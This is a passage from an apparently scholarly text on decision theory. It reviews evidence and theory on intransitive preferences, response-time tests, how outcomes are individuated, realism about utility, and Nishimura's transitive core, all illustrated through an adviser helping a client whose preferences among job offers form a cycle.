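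Tversky tried this on 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of the pattern. They came back once a week for five weeks and chose between each pair of gambles 20 times in all, with other gambles mixed in to make it harder to remember earlier answers. One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time.

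To allow for wavering, Tversky counted a student as preferring whichever gamble they chose more than half the time, and tested whether the resulting preferences were transitive, a condition called *weak stochastic transitivity*. Six of the eight students violated it, and by Tversky's test the violations of five were too large to blame on chance. One of them explained afterwards that he picked the higher payoff when the gambles differed little and the higher probability when they differed a lot. When Tversky asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, the student said he didn't think so, but was not sure.

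In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne showed that Tversky had used the wrong statistical distribution. With the right one, only one student's violation of transitivity was significant. Myung and colleagues supported Tversky's original conclusion in 2005, using Bayesian methods to compare a particular set of models.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez ran a larger test on students they had not selected for signs of intransitivity. They gave Tversky's gambles to 417 students, asking about each pair twice, and offered another 327 students the same chances of prizes a hundred times as large. They looked for students who repeated a cycle among a, c and e. After allowing for errors, they estimated that about 5% of the first group and 1% of the second had truly intransitive preferences. Most students preferred the gamble with the better chance of winning. In a further experiment, Birnbaum and Gutierrez showed the chances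 as pictures instead of numbers, which makes a small difference easier to overlook, and found only slightly more intransitivity.

Several experimenters found that preference cycles in the direction predicted by regret theory were more common than cycles in the opposite direction. But Birnbaum and Gutierrez note that transitive preferences can produce the same imbalance if people make more errors on some comparisons than on others.

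An adviser should therefore not assume that a client's preferences are intransitive because her choices resemble those of Tversky's subjects. He can ask her about A, B and C again a week later, with the questions in a different order and unrelated ones in between. Suppose he does, and the client gives the same answers.

### Changes of mind

Repetition does not help if the client's preferences keep changing. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a student who meets his dissertation supervisor three times a week and lets her choose between two places on campus. Over the months, she chooses the alumni centre over the library two times in three, the library over the coffee shop two times in three, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two times in three. The student begins to doubt her rationality. Her ranking is coherent on any given day, but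 it changes between days because she teaches in a different building on each of the three days and always picks the nearer place.

The client could be in the same position. Her ranking could be A, B, C on days when she cared only about pay, B, C, A on days when she cared only about interest, and C, A, B on days when she cared only about location. If each ranking were equally common, she would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Her choices would violate weak stochastic transitivity even though she never made a mistake or had a circular preference. She would have a different utility function on each kind of day, and the adviser would need to find out which one she wanted to live by.

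Changes of mind can explain only some patterns of choice. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the claims "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the frequencies of these three choices can add up to at most 2, however often the client switches between rankings. This is a form of the *triangle inequality*. If she made each choice 90% of the time, the total would be 2.7, which changing rankings could not explain.

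When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data, only one of his eight students failed it by a significant margin. They repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they had not preselected, using Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices and two other sets. This gave 54 tests, one for each student and set of gambles. Only two showed a significant violation, about as many as one would expect by chance, and both came from the same student. These results are good evidence that such choices do not require intransitive preferences, but they do not establish that the students' preferences were transitive. The explanation allows a person's ranking to change between any two answers, even within the same session.

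Transitive preferences can also fail the triangle inequality. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) describes someone who always prefers x to y and y to z, but who chooses wrongly 5% of the time between x and y or between y and z, and 25% of the time between x and z. She chooses x over y with frequency 0.95, y over z with frequency 0.95, and z over x with frequency 0.25. These add up to 2.15, which is above the test's limit of 2.

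An adviser can put all three comparisons to the client together, which an experimenter working from a record of past choices cannot do. Tversky's car buyer might say at the end that he had changed his mind about what the accessories were worth. A client who sees her three answers side by side and stands by them all cannot explain them by a change of mind.

### What response times add

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found a way to get more information from repeated choices by also recording how long each one takes. The method relies on two well-established findings, that people make fewer errors and decide faster when their preference is stronger. A slow choice is therefore more likely to be an error.

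Suppose someone chooses C over A in 13 trials out of 20. To tell whether she really prefers C, we set a deadline and count only the choices she made before it. If C is at least level with A at every possible deadline, and ahead at some, she strictly prefers C. If most of her fastest choices were for A, her overall majority for C settles nothing. In symbols, the condition is that for every time t,

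p(C, A) × F(C, A)(t) ≥ p(A, C) × F(A, C)(t),

where p(C, A) is how often she chooses C over A, and F(C, A)(t) is the share of those choices that she makes within time t.

The proof assumes that the strength of her preference varies from trial to trial around a fixed average, and that she decides faster when it is stronger. If C passes the test, the average must favour C. If she is coherent, each strength is a difference between two utilities, even if her ranking changes between trials. The average strengths are then differences between average utilities, which cannot form a cycle. So if all the preferences in a cycle pass the test, neither random slips nor changes of mind can explain the cycle.

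Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two existing sets of data on choices between gambles. In one, 60 people had compared 20 pairs of gambles 48 times each. In the other, 30 people had compared ten pairs 20 times each while lying in a brain scanner. The researchers looked at every closed loop of gambles that people had compared step by step:

| | 60-person data | 30-person data |
|---|---|---|
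| Choices for which the test established a preference | 57% | 77% |
| Loops in which majority choices were intransitive | 21% | 15% |
| Intransitive loops, out of those with every preference established | 19% | 14% |
| Share of intransitive majority patterns that the test confirmed | 19% | 40% |

People varied widely around these averages. In the smaller data set, some had no confirmed cycles, while for one participant half of the loops that the test could settle were cyclic. A typical cycle came from accepting a series of small trade-offs and then undoing them all in a single choice. One person in the scanner usually chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425, and the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450. But the same person usually chose the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400, and all three preferences passed the test.

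Alós-Ferrer and colleagues regard this as conclusive evidence that some people have nontransitive preferences. It is the best evidence so far, but it depends on speed being a good guide to strength of preference. The test could give the wrong result for someone who rushed her answers on the days when she cared most about pay. The theorem also concerns true choice frequencies, which 20 trials can only estimate. The participant in the example chose the $450 gamble over the $400 one in 12 of 20 trials, and a fair coin would land heads at least that often about a quarter of the time.

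Without response times, the question may have no answer. Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023), in *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*, compare two kinds of people. Both attach a value to each option on its own, which an experimenter could measure by asking what they would pay for it. People of one kind see an option differently depending on what is next to it, so their preferences can be nontransitive, and they choose each option in proportion to how strongly it then attracts them. People of the other kind have values that never affect one another, but they like to vary their choices. They choose the probabilities p of taking the various options so as to maximise

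Σ vₐpₐ − C(p),

where vₐ is the value of option a and C(p) is the psychological cost of that particular mixture.

Fosgerau and Rehbeck prove that these models predict exactly the same behaviour if the nontransitive one satisfies a monotonicity condition. Roughly, the condition is that a person chooses an option more often if its own value rises and nothing else changes. (The full condition, *cyclic monotonicity*, extends this to any series of changes in the values that ends where it began.)

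The transitive model can produce a cycle. Suppose the client values A, B and C equally, and that when she chooses between A and B, her cost is (p − 2/3)², where p is the probability that she takes A. She minimises this cost by taking A two times in three. If similar costs favour B over C and C over A, the choices she makes most often will form a cycle, though her values do not. Fosgerau and Rehbeck analyse one set of options at a time, so their result allows the costs to differ between pairs in this way. Transitivity is therefore a weaker claim here than it was for Ruth, whose single ranking explained all her choices.

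The two papers conflict less than they first appear to. Fosgerau and Rehbeck conclude that researchers need evidence besides choices to identify nontransitive preferences, and suggest decision times as one possibility, citing an earlier draft by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues. The adviser also has the client's own explanation that she counts attributes. This rule produces her cycle every time, without costs or errors. He should still treat such explanations with some care, because none of the students in a second experiment by Tversky, on college admissions, realised that their choices were intransitive, and some emphatically denied that they could be.

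### Options described too coarsely

An apparent cycle may also come from giving two different options the same name. In Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991), a man called Maurice prefers a trip to Rome to mountaineering in the Alps, because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying would be cowardly when he could have gone to the mountains.

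Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down Rome is different from staying at home after turning down the Alps, because only the second involves cowardice. From best to worst, his ranking is then home without cowardice, Rome, the Alps, and home with cowardice, which an ordinal utility function can represent. People who make the common choices in Allais's problem can defend them in the same way, by distinguishing two ways of winning nothing.

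The client's cycle disappears as easily. If "C when A was on offer" is a different option from "C when B was on offer", and we split A and B in the same way, she has only these three preferences:

- A when B was on offer, over B when A was on offer
- B when C was on offer, over C when B was on offer
- C when A was on offer, over A when C was on offer

No option appears twice, so the preferences cannot form a cycle.

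### Options described too finely

This solution would work whatever the client's reasons were, and whichever job she chose from each pair. For any series of choices, we can describe each option as "x, chosen from this set on this occasion", then assign a utility of 1 to everything the person chose and 0 to everything she rejected. Under that assignment, she has maximised utility every time. An adviser who accepts such descriptions will never find anyone incoherent, so a client learns nothing about herself by passing his test. Explanations that appeal to intransitive preferences can be just as uninformative. Fosgerau and Rehbeck point out that their nontransitive model fits any behaviour without the monotonicity condition, because one can set the strength of each preference equal to the observed frequency of choice.

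Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* (2008), uses cyclical preferences to argue that the principle of maximising utility is empty. Someone who chooses A over B, then B over C, then C over A gets what she prefers each time, so we can describe each choice as maximising utility. The principle excludes her only if something else requires her choices to be consistent with one another. Piper thinks this requirement has to come from a more basic conception of rationality. A decision theorist can answer that the representation theorems already require a single utility function to fit all her choices. But this answer works only if the C she rejected for B is the same option as the C she chose over A, and the theorems do not specify when two options are the same.

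Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may count staying at home as two options, because cowardice is a plausible reason for him to prefer one way of staying at home to the other. The client has no such reason, since job C has the same pay, work and location whether she turned down A or B to get it. By Broome's standard, job C is therefore one option and her preferences are intransitive.

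Broome uses this to attack moderate Humeanism, the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. A moderate Humean needs some limit on redescribing outcomes, because otherwise any set of preferences would count as coherent. But Broome's limit implies that some preferences, such as a preference between two outcomes that differ only trivially, are irrational even if they fit with all the agent's other preferences. Anyone who accepts the limit must therefore give up the view that coherence is enough to make preferences rationally acceptable.

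In *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, Mamou replies on behalf of the moderate Humean. He argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem already captures everything that matters to the agent. If cowardice matters to Maurice, a description of his problem that leaves it out is a bad one, and his adviser can correct the description without deciding whether cowardice ought to matter. Mamou also points out that philosophers who believe in irrational preferences have no agreed list of them. An adviser who follows Broome would have to rely on his own view of what is worth caring about, which is hard to reconcile with advising a client on her own terms.

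Mamou's reply works only if the adviser can find out what matters to the client from something other than the choices that need explaining. Otherwise anyone could explain away any cycle by saying that the rejected option mattered. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, criticises attempts to save the requirements of decision theory by redescribing outcomes, and discusses Broome's warning that such redescription can leave transitivity empty.

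The adviser can check by asking how the client would feel if an option disappeared before she chose. If Maurice minds the cowardice of refusing the Alps, he should be relieved to hear that the mountaineering trip is off and he can stay at home without refusing it. Similarly, if the client thought that turning down A made C a better job, she should hope that firm A would not withdraw its offer before she accepted C. She says it would make no difference, so neither Mamou's view nor Broome's gives the adviser grounds for splitting C. The two views would differ for someone who sincerely cared about something trivial, such as whether the rejected firm's name began with a vowel. A Humean adviser would include this in the description of her options, but Broome would not.

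### Gaps mistaken for indifference

The adviser's last check is whether the agent lacks a preference between some options. The man who could not compare the army with the priesthood looked intransitive to an observer who mistook his varying choices for indifference. Experiments like Tversky's make this mistake easy, because participants must pick one option from every pair. Regenwetter and colleagues object that it is unrealistic to rule out indifference or the lack of a preference when gambles involve complicated trade-offs. They add that people who choose each option about half the time are especially likely to produce majority cycles by chance.

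Response times offer limited help here. In a 2023 version of their paper, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that they test each pair of options separately, so they can detect a cycle even if the person has gaps elsewhere in her preferences. But when a pair fails the test, they cannot tell whether she has no preference or just gave noisy answers.

It is better to let people decline to choose. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) showed 308 participants 15 sets of lotteries five times each and let them avoid or postpone a choice at a small expected cost. Without that cost, people might decline just to save themselves the effort of thinking.

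The adviser can do something similar by accepting "equally good" and "I can't compare them" as answers. If the client said she couldn't compare A and B, her preferences for B over C and for C over A would be consistent with ranking B first, and there would be no cycle. If she said A and B were equally good, she would still have a cycle, with one indifference and two strict preferences. In fact she has a strict preference in all three pairs, and she will have to revise at least one of them before any method of repair can give her a coherent ranking.

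## What failing the test shows about the agent's utility

The client has stood by all three strict preferences, so no utility function fits them. A formalist would infer that she has no utility function, at least for A, B and C. A realist can reject this inference because he takes her preferences to be only evidence of how strongly she wants each offer, and evidence can mislead.

### Utility as description and utility as desire

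Realism is closer to the original idea of utility. Until the early twentieth century, according to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, people widely understood utility as a psychological quantity, often the balance of pleasure over pain. Then Pareto made preference the basic notion, and in 1934 Hicks and Allen argued for dropping everything except the ranking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Von Neumann and Morgenstern brought back numerical utilities ten years later, but derived them from preferences over gambles, so it was natural to treat the numbers as only a description of those preferences.

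A modern realist can accept that people want things other than pleasure. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treats the utility of an outcome as the extent to which a person wants it, for whatever reason, including cravings, moral commitments and her image of herself. A soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades gives that outcome a high utility. The book argues that all these motives can be combined in a single number because a person who faces a decision has to make one choice, so she must somehow weigh them against each other. The client's case is a difficulty for this argument because she will end up in one job but could pick it by tossing a coin, so choosing one does not show that she has weighed her motives.

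*Desire, preference, and utilitarianism* (Pruss 2025) gives a reason to think that desires contain more than preferences do. Adding the same amount to all of someone's utilities leaves her preferences unchanged, but it may move some outcomes from negative to positive. Someone who would be glad to keep job D seems really different from someone who would be miserable in it, even if they rank the four jobs alike. Pruss is interested in the zero point between negative and positive utility because one form of utilitarianism needs it to determine whether adding a person to the population makes things better or worse.

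Some researchers go further and hold that specific areas of the brain literally compute utility. *The Futile Search for True Utility* (Fumagalli 2013) discusses their proposals to supplement the economist's notion of utility with a neuro-psychological one. If they were right, an adviser could in principle look for the client's utilities without asking about her preferences.

### What each view offers the client

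Suppose the client wants A with a strength of 10, B with 8 and C with 7, and prefers C to A only because she counts attributes. A realist adviser could then tell her that this preference misrepresents her desires and that she should take A. But he would need evidence of those strengths that doesn't come from her preferences. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, follow Christensen in pointing out that beliefs and desires are connected to many other mental states, including anger and fear. The adviser might therefore ask how disappointed she would be to lose each offer. But emotions are also unreliable evidence. Meacham and Weisberg mention people who know that cockroaches are harmless and would still rather leave the room than brush one off the desk.

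Even if realism is true, the client may have no utility function for the adviser to find. Elliott (2017), in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, holds that beliefs and desires are real and come in degrees. But he also thinks it is close to true by definition that anyone who gives x a higher utility than y prefers x to y. If so, the client cannot have utilities for all three offers, since no numbers match her cycle. Elliott's own example of someone who plausibly has preferences without utilities is a person with such a cycle. He allows that this person might still have utilities that depend on context, so the strength of the client's desire for A could depend on whether she compares it with B or C.

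The realist adviser's hope therefore depends on how far preferences can differ from desires. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, as Meacham and Weisberg treat it, then habit, fear or temptation can easily make it differ from what a person wants. This happens less easily if a preference is a considered judgement about which job is more desirable, as the client's preferences are.

The formalist adviser can tell the client to revise her preferences until some utility function fits them. Thoma noticed that this instruction had replaced advice about means. Meacham and Weisberg add that the instruction does not determine which option a person should take, since every option maximises expected utility relative to *some* pair of probability and utility functions. The client could become coherent by putting any of the three offers first. She could even put D first, if she were willing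 to give up the preferences she holds most firmly.

### Fitting a utility function without having it

Ruth's preferences fit a utility function, but that may not show that the function describes her. Meacham and Weisberg point out that a cash machine fits the description of a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine a blow to the head that gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves Holmes's own preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to come to harm but still prefers the action that keeps her safe. Since his preferences are the same, a representation theorem assigns him the same utilities as before, even though they no longer match his desires.

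Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, raised a different doubt, about the other half of the representation. Preferences that fit probabilities and expected utility also fit strengths of belief that break the laws of probability, so long as we change the rule that combines them with utilities. Take Ruth's choice between accepting B and waiting. In place of each probability p, let her strength of belief be

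b = 9p + 1,

which runs from 1 for an impossibility to 10 for a certainty. And suppose that instead of adding up the products p × u, she adds up the quantities b × u − u:

| If she waits | p | b | u | p × u | b × u − u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She gets A | 0.6 | 6.4 | 1 | 0.60 | 5.40 |
| She gets C | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| She keeps D | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 12 | | 0.75 | 6.75 |

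Ruth is certain to get B if she accepts it, so accepting has a value of 10 × 0.8 − 0.8 = 7.2 under the new rule. She should accept B, as before. The two rules always rank the options the same way, because b × u − u equals 9 × p × u, and multiplying every total by nine does not change their order. But her strengths of belief in the three possibilities add up to 12, which is more than the 10 she would give a certainty, so they are not probabilities on any scale.

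Savage's theorem shows that only one probability function fits her preferences. But Elliott stresses in another 2017 paper, *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, that this uniqueness holds only relative to a choice of decision rule and to assumptions about the functions the rule uses.

Zynda treats all the representations as notational variants and counts as real only what they have in common. On this view, Ruth thinks that A is more likely than C, but there is no fact about how much more. Meacham and Weisberg think this leaves out too much. It rules out the natural explanation of why people hesitate more over some bets than others, which is that the gap between their degrees of belief is smaller. It also rules out saying that one person is more confident of something than another is.

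In a later paper, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott argues for a position in between, which he calls structural realism. On this view, Zynda's two representations are different ways of writing down the same beliefs, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit are different ways of writing down the same temperature. Hájek had objected that b cannot represent rational beliefs because it is not a probability function. Elliott answers that beliefs are not functions of any kind, so representing them with a probability function does not rule out representing them with another function too.

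He does not think every alternative is harmless. Suppose Ruth thinks firm A is equally likely to prosper or fold. Her preferences also fit a second hypothesis, that she is 80% confident it will prosper but every outcome matters to her 0.625 times as much if it prospers and 2.5 times as much if it folds. The two fit equally well because 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5. Savage's method excludes the second hypothesis by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state. A formalist sees no difference between the two hypotheses, but a structural realist does, and an adviser might want to know which is true. If the adviser has good evidence that the odds are even, then on the first hypothesis Ruth has nothing to learn from him. On the second she is overconfident, and correcting her would change what she ought to choose.

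### Meacham and Weisberg's dilemma

A theorist needs a further assumption to conclude that numbers that fit Ruth's preferences also describe her beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this assumption will be either an unsupported empirical claim or a definition that makes the theory uninteresting.

On the empirical version, the numbers describe what people actually believe and want. That would mean people maximise expected utility, and there is a lot of evidence that they do not. Many shoppers will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. Their utility could include a special pleasure in bargains that are large relative to the price, but if utility has to absorb every bias and impulse in this way, it becomes whatever remains of a preference once we have subtracted belief. A theorist might claim only that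 the numbers are approximately right, but other theories, such as prospect theory, approximate people's behaviour better. Or he might claim that the numbers would be right for someone whose preferences satisfied all the axioms, but nobody has ever studied such a person, so there is no evidence for or against this claim.

The other option is to define a person's utilities as whatever the theorem assigns to her. Meacham and Weisberg object that the rule of maximising expected utility is then useless as advice, because Ruth follows it automatically and it does not apply to the client. Thoma gives the same reason.

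They conclude that the theorems cannot justify the rule of maximising expected utility either. Suppose that Jones would get the most expected utility from drinking a glass of whisky, but he pours it down the sink. He still satisfies every axiom if his preferences match those of some coherent person who disapproves of drinking. The weaker conclusion that people ought to behave *as if* they maximised expected utility only repeats the demand to satisfy the axioms, which the argument took as a premise.

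Christensen had tried to avoid the problem by replacing the descriptive assumption with a norm that a person who is more confident of one event than of another ought to prefer staking a prize on the first. He argued that if her preferences also satisfy the axioms, her degrees of belief must be probabilities. But the norm constrains only the order of her beliefs, so it permits both p and Zynda's b, along with much stranger functions.

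Defenders more often reply with what Elliott calls *preference functionalism*, the view that what makes something a belief or desire of a given strength is largely the pattern of preferences it tends to produce. A functionalist can say that Meacham and Weisberg's Holmes case is not a real possibility. If Holmes would still do everything he can to protect Irene Adler, it is hard to see how he has acquired Moriarty's desires. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this reply and answer that it assumes the connection they want defenders to argue for. Elliott is sympathetic to functionalism but doubts that preferences alone determine what a person believes, because beliefs also respond to perception and reasoning.

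A more modest defence separates using the theorems to justify claims about rational belief and desire from using them to measure degrees of belief and desire. Bradley complains in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* that decision theorists have rarely drawn this distinction. The dilemma is a strong objection to using the theorems as a justification, but a much weaker one against an adviser who already has grounds for thinking that Ruth roughly maximises expected utility over simple gambles, and who uses her answers to estimate how much she wants each job. Even Meacham and Weisberg favour treating belief and desire as ordinary psychological notions that further research can make more precise, and defending the expected utility rule as one defends a claim in ethics, by its fit with considered judgements about cases.

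### A theorem for irrational agents

The dilemma is serious in large part because so few people satisfy the usual axioms. Elliott responds by proving a theorem with weaker requirements. It applies to someone who ranks a set of outcomes and simple gambles, each of which gives one outcome if some proposition is true and another if it is false. She has to behave like an expected utility maximiser within this set, but her preferences over more complicated gambles are unrestricted. Elliott notes that one cannot formulate the Allais problem with gambles of the simple kind. She also doesn't need to notice all the logical consequences of her beliefs.

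The construction goes back to Ramsey and has three steps, which we can follow with Ruth:

1. The adviser looks for a proposition that she treats as having an even chance. She prefers A to D. If she does not care whether she gets A on heads and D on tails or the other way round, then her degree of belief in heads must be one half.
2. He uses the coin to compare differences in utility. Ruth would rather have B on heads and C on tails than A on heads and D on tails. So A's lead over B matters less to her than C's lead over D, which agrees with her earlier utilities of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0. With enough such comparisons, he can recover her utilities up to a choice of zero and unit.
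3. He uses the utilities to find her other degrees of belief. If a gamble that gives A when a proposition P is true and D when it is false is exactly as good as B, then her belief in P is (0.8 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0.8.

In general, for a gamble that gives x if P is true and y if it is false,

Cr(P) = (u(gamble) − u(y)) / (u(x) − u(y)),

where Cr(P) is her degree of belief in P.

If we assume that she values these gambles at their expected utility, her degrees of belief are unique, but they can be quite irrational. Her degrees of belief in P and its negation must add up to 1, but in one of Elliott's examples a person believes P to degree 0.75 and "P or Q" to degree 0.25, although "P or Q" is true whenever P is. Elliott wants the theorem to allow such beliefs because it is about ordinary people, whose beliefs are not perfectly ordered.

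Elliott thinks his least plausible axiom is the one requiring the formula to give the same answer whatever the prizes are. Without it, the adviser gets a range for the agent's degree of belief. If she values a gamble on P between two good jobs halfway between the worse job and the better one, but a gamble on P between two bad jobs only a quarter of the way from the worse to the better, then her degree of belief in P lies somewhere from 0.25 to 0.5. Elliott reads this range as a limit on what she might believe, and leaves open whether her belief is vague or her valuations are careless. He also shows how to drop the requirement of a complete ranking by using sets of utilities, which makes her degrees of belief less definite too.

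Elliott keeps transitivity, which the client's preferences among A, B and C violate. The agents in the title may be wrong about logic and probability and may often fail to maximise expected utility, but their preferences cannot form a cycle among the outcomes the theorem covers. Elliott thinks people come close to satisfying this condition under normal circumstances, and Birnbaum and Gutierrez's experiments, which found few confirmed cycles, give his view some support. That doesn't help the adviser with this client. The adviser could apply the theorem after leaving out one of her three offers, but the theorem gives no basis for choosing which one.

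Neth proves a related result in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023), showing how to ascribe probabilities to partly irrational agents from weak assumptions about their rationality. These probabilities describe what a person believes, so they would not by themselves rank the client's offers.

### Advising someone who already has a ranking

Suppose that Ruth's preferences do satisfy Savage's axioms and the numbers describe her accurately. The philosopher Martin Peterson argues in *Non-Bayesian Decision Theory* (2008) that the theorems would still give her no guidance. Savage's axioms require a complete ranking of acts, including accepting B and waiting, so Ruth already prefers one to the other. The adviser works out her utilities from this preference and many others, then tells her that the act she prefers has the higher expected utility. If she does not yet know which act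 she prefers, her ranking is incomplete and the theorem does not apply to her.

The adviser did tell Ruth something, since he asked her only about simple gambles between A and D and worked out from her answers that she should not wait. A person with a few firm preferences and many gaps can learn a good deal from such calculations. But anyone who replies to Peterson in this way concedes part of his point, because the result depends on axioms such as independence, which connect the simple cases to the hard one. If Ruth hears the result and would still rather wait, the axioms imply that she must change something, but she could restore coherence just as well by revising her answers about the gambles. Expected utility would give her a reason to accept B only if the utilities measured something that should guide her preference between the two acts, which a realist may believe but a formalist cannot.

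The economist Charles Manski makes a related complaint in *Actualist Rationality* (2011). A decision maker wants to choose reasonably from the options in front of her. She is not concerned with whether her choice is consistent with what she would have done in hypothetical situations, and it is unclear why prescriptions for her should be based on that. The client might welcome this complaint, because all four jobs are open to her, so a choice between only A and B, or only B and C, is hypothetical. But the complaint does not remove her problem, because Manski assumes that the decision maker wants to maximise welfare and is uncertain only about how much of it each option will bring. The client knows everything about the jobs and still has no measure that ranks one of them best.

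### Starting from the values of outcomes

Peterson's *From Outcomes to Acts* (2004) calls the standard approach *ex post* because it starts with preferences among risky acts and derives probabilities and utilities from them. His alternative, the *ex ante* approach, starts with the outcomes and derives the ranking of acts. Roughly, he assumes that an act certain to bring a given utility has that utility, that an act with a better outcome in every state is better, that dividing states into equally probable ones doesn't change an act's value, and that some gain in one of two equally probable states can make up for a small loss in the other.

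In Ruth's case, we can divide waiting into ten equally probable states, with utilities of 1 in six of them, 0.5 in three and 0 in one. If we take a little utility away from a good state, we can add enough to a bad one to compensate. If the gain required is always the same for a loss of a given size, it has to equal the loss. If it were larger, she could make the exchange in one direction and then the other, and end up better off in both states with an act that was supposedly no better. So we can level out the ten states one exchange at a time until each has a utility of 0.75. We can therefore conclude, without asking Ruth how she feels about waiting, that it is worth the same to her as a certain 0.75, which is less than B's 0.8.

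The assumption about compensation matters most. Someone who makes the common choices in Allais's problem especially dislikes the worst outcome, and would want more than an equal gain elsewhere to compensate for making it worse.

Easwaran takes a similar route in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*. He treats probabilities and utilities as given and starts from dominance, the principle that one should prefer an act whose outcome is better in every state. He then adds conditions under which a person should be indifferent between two acts. The resulting theory gives all the verdicts of standard expected utility theory, plus some in cases where expected utilities are infinite or undefined. It needs assumptions about as strong as the usual ones, though he can weaken them slightly without proving a new theorem each time. It suits philosophers who think that a person's degrees of belief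 should fit the evidence and are more basic than her preferences.

Both theories would let an adviser guide someone who knows what she wants and is undecided about what to do. But the client's choice involves no uncertainty, so "take A" has job A as its only outcome, and a theory that needs the value of each job before it can rank her acts has no values to rank them by.

Her cycle would also set dominance against one of the most natural conditions for indifference, that two acts are equally good if they give the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Suppose a recruiter offers to place her at random, and that three equally likely events will decide where she goes:

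| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme X | A | B | C |
| Scheme Y | B | C | A |

In every event, she prefers the job she would get under scheme X to the one she would get under scheme Y, so dominance favours X. Yet both schemes give her a one-in-three chance of each job, so she ought to be indifferent between them. Someone with a utility for each job could never face this conflict, because X could beat Y in every event only if the sum of the three jobs' utilities were greater than itself.

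## Finding the closest coherent ranking

Three of the client's six preferences, those for each offer over her current job, conflict with none of the others. Her adviser could keep these three and leave the rest open. Or he could look for the complete ranking closest to her choices and treat any choice that doesn't fit it as a mistake. Economists have developed exact methods for both approaches, using only the choices and no theory of why some of them went wrong.

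### Testing each preference against every third option

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, assumes that a person has a complete and transitive ranking but sometimes chooses wrongly, so that her choices reveal a distorted version of it. To find the parts worth trusting, he checks each preference against every other option. In the *transitive core*, x is at least as good as y if two things hold for every option z:

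- If she weakly prefers z to x, she also weakly prefers z to y.
- If she weakly prefers y to z, she also weakly prefers x to z.

Option x ranks strictly above y if x meets the conditions with respect to y but y does not meet them with respect to x. The resulting ranking is always transitive. If x meets the conditions with respect to y, and y meets them with respect to w, then anything at least as good as x is at least as good as y, and therefore at least as good as w. The other condition carries over in the same way.

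The transitive core drops the client's preference for A over B because she prefers C to A but not to B. Similarly, it drops her preference for B over C because of A, and her preference for C over A because of B. It keeps her preference for A over D. The only other job she ranks at least as high as A is C, which she also prefers to D, and she ranks D below every other job. The same reasoning applies to B and C, so the core ranks all three offers above D but doesn't rank them against one another.

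Nishimura proves that, with more than three possible options, only this rule satisfies the following six conditions when preferences are complete:

- *Prudence*: infer that x is at least as good as y only if the person's choices reveal that preference.
- *Revealed preference*: accept any revealed preference that is not part of a cycle.
- *Neutrality*: renaming the options makes no difference.
- *Inverse*: if all the revealed preferences are turned round, the inferred ranking turns round too.
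- *Downward consistency*: an inference about x and y from choices among many options still holds if we look at only some of those options.
- *Upward consistency*: an inference about x and y that holds in every group of three containing them holds overall.

Neutrality and prudence explain why the adviser learns nothing about A, B and C. If we rename A as B, B as C, and C as A, the cycle is unchanged. A neutral rule that put A above B would therefore have to put B above C and C above A. By transitivity, B would then be at least as good as A, which prudence forbids because she never preferred B to A. The same symmetry arises for any method that ignores the names of the offers.

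The adviser can recover more from other cycles. Suppose the coffee drinker can tell two cups apart only if they differ by at least 50 grains of sugar. She is indifferent between the first cup and the second, but she can tell the 51st cup from the first, which has 50 fewer grains, and not from the second. She therefore weakly prefers the 51st cup to the second but not to the first, so the core ranks the first above the second. Similar comparisons rank every other pair of neighbouring cups, so the adviser recovers her whole ranking by sweetness, including differences she can't taste. Nishimura proves a general version of this result for semiorders. He also shows that for people who feel regret, such as the employee comparing bonus schemes, the core ranks one scheme above another if it pays at least as much in every case and more in at least one, though this does not help her with schemes X,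 Y and Z.

One odd preference can also make the method lose a lot of information. Suppose someone ranks ten jobs in perfect order, except that she prefers the tenth to the first. Every one of her preferences is then part of a cycle, so an adviser who discarded all preferences in cycles would keep none. The core keeps the ranking of jobs two to nine, but it no longer ranks the first job against any of the others, because she prefers the tenth job to the first and prefers jobs two to nine to the tenth.

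An adviser who wants a complete ranking could go back to the scores from the test for a utility function. Nishimura notes that these scores never contradict the core. But in the ten-job example, the first and second jobs get equal scores, just as the client's three offers wrongly did.

### Extending the core to gambles

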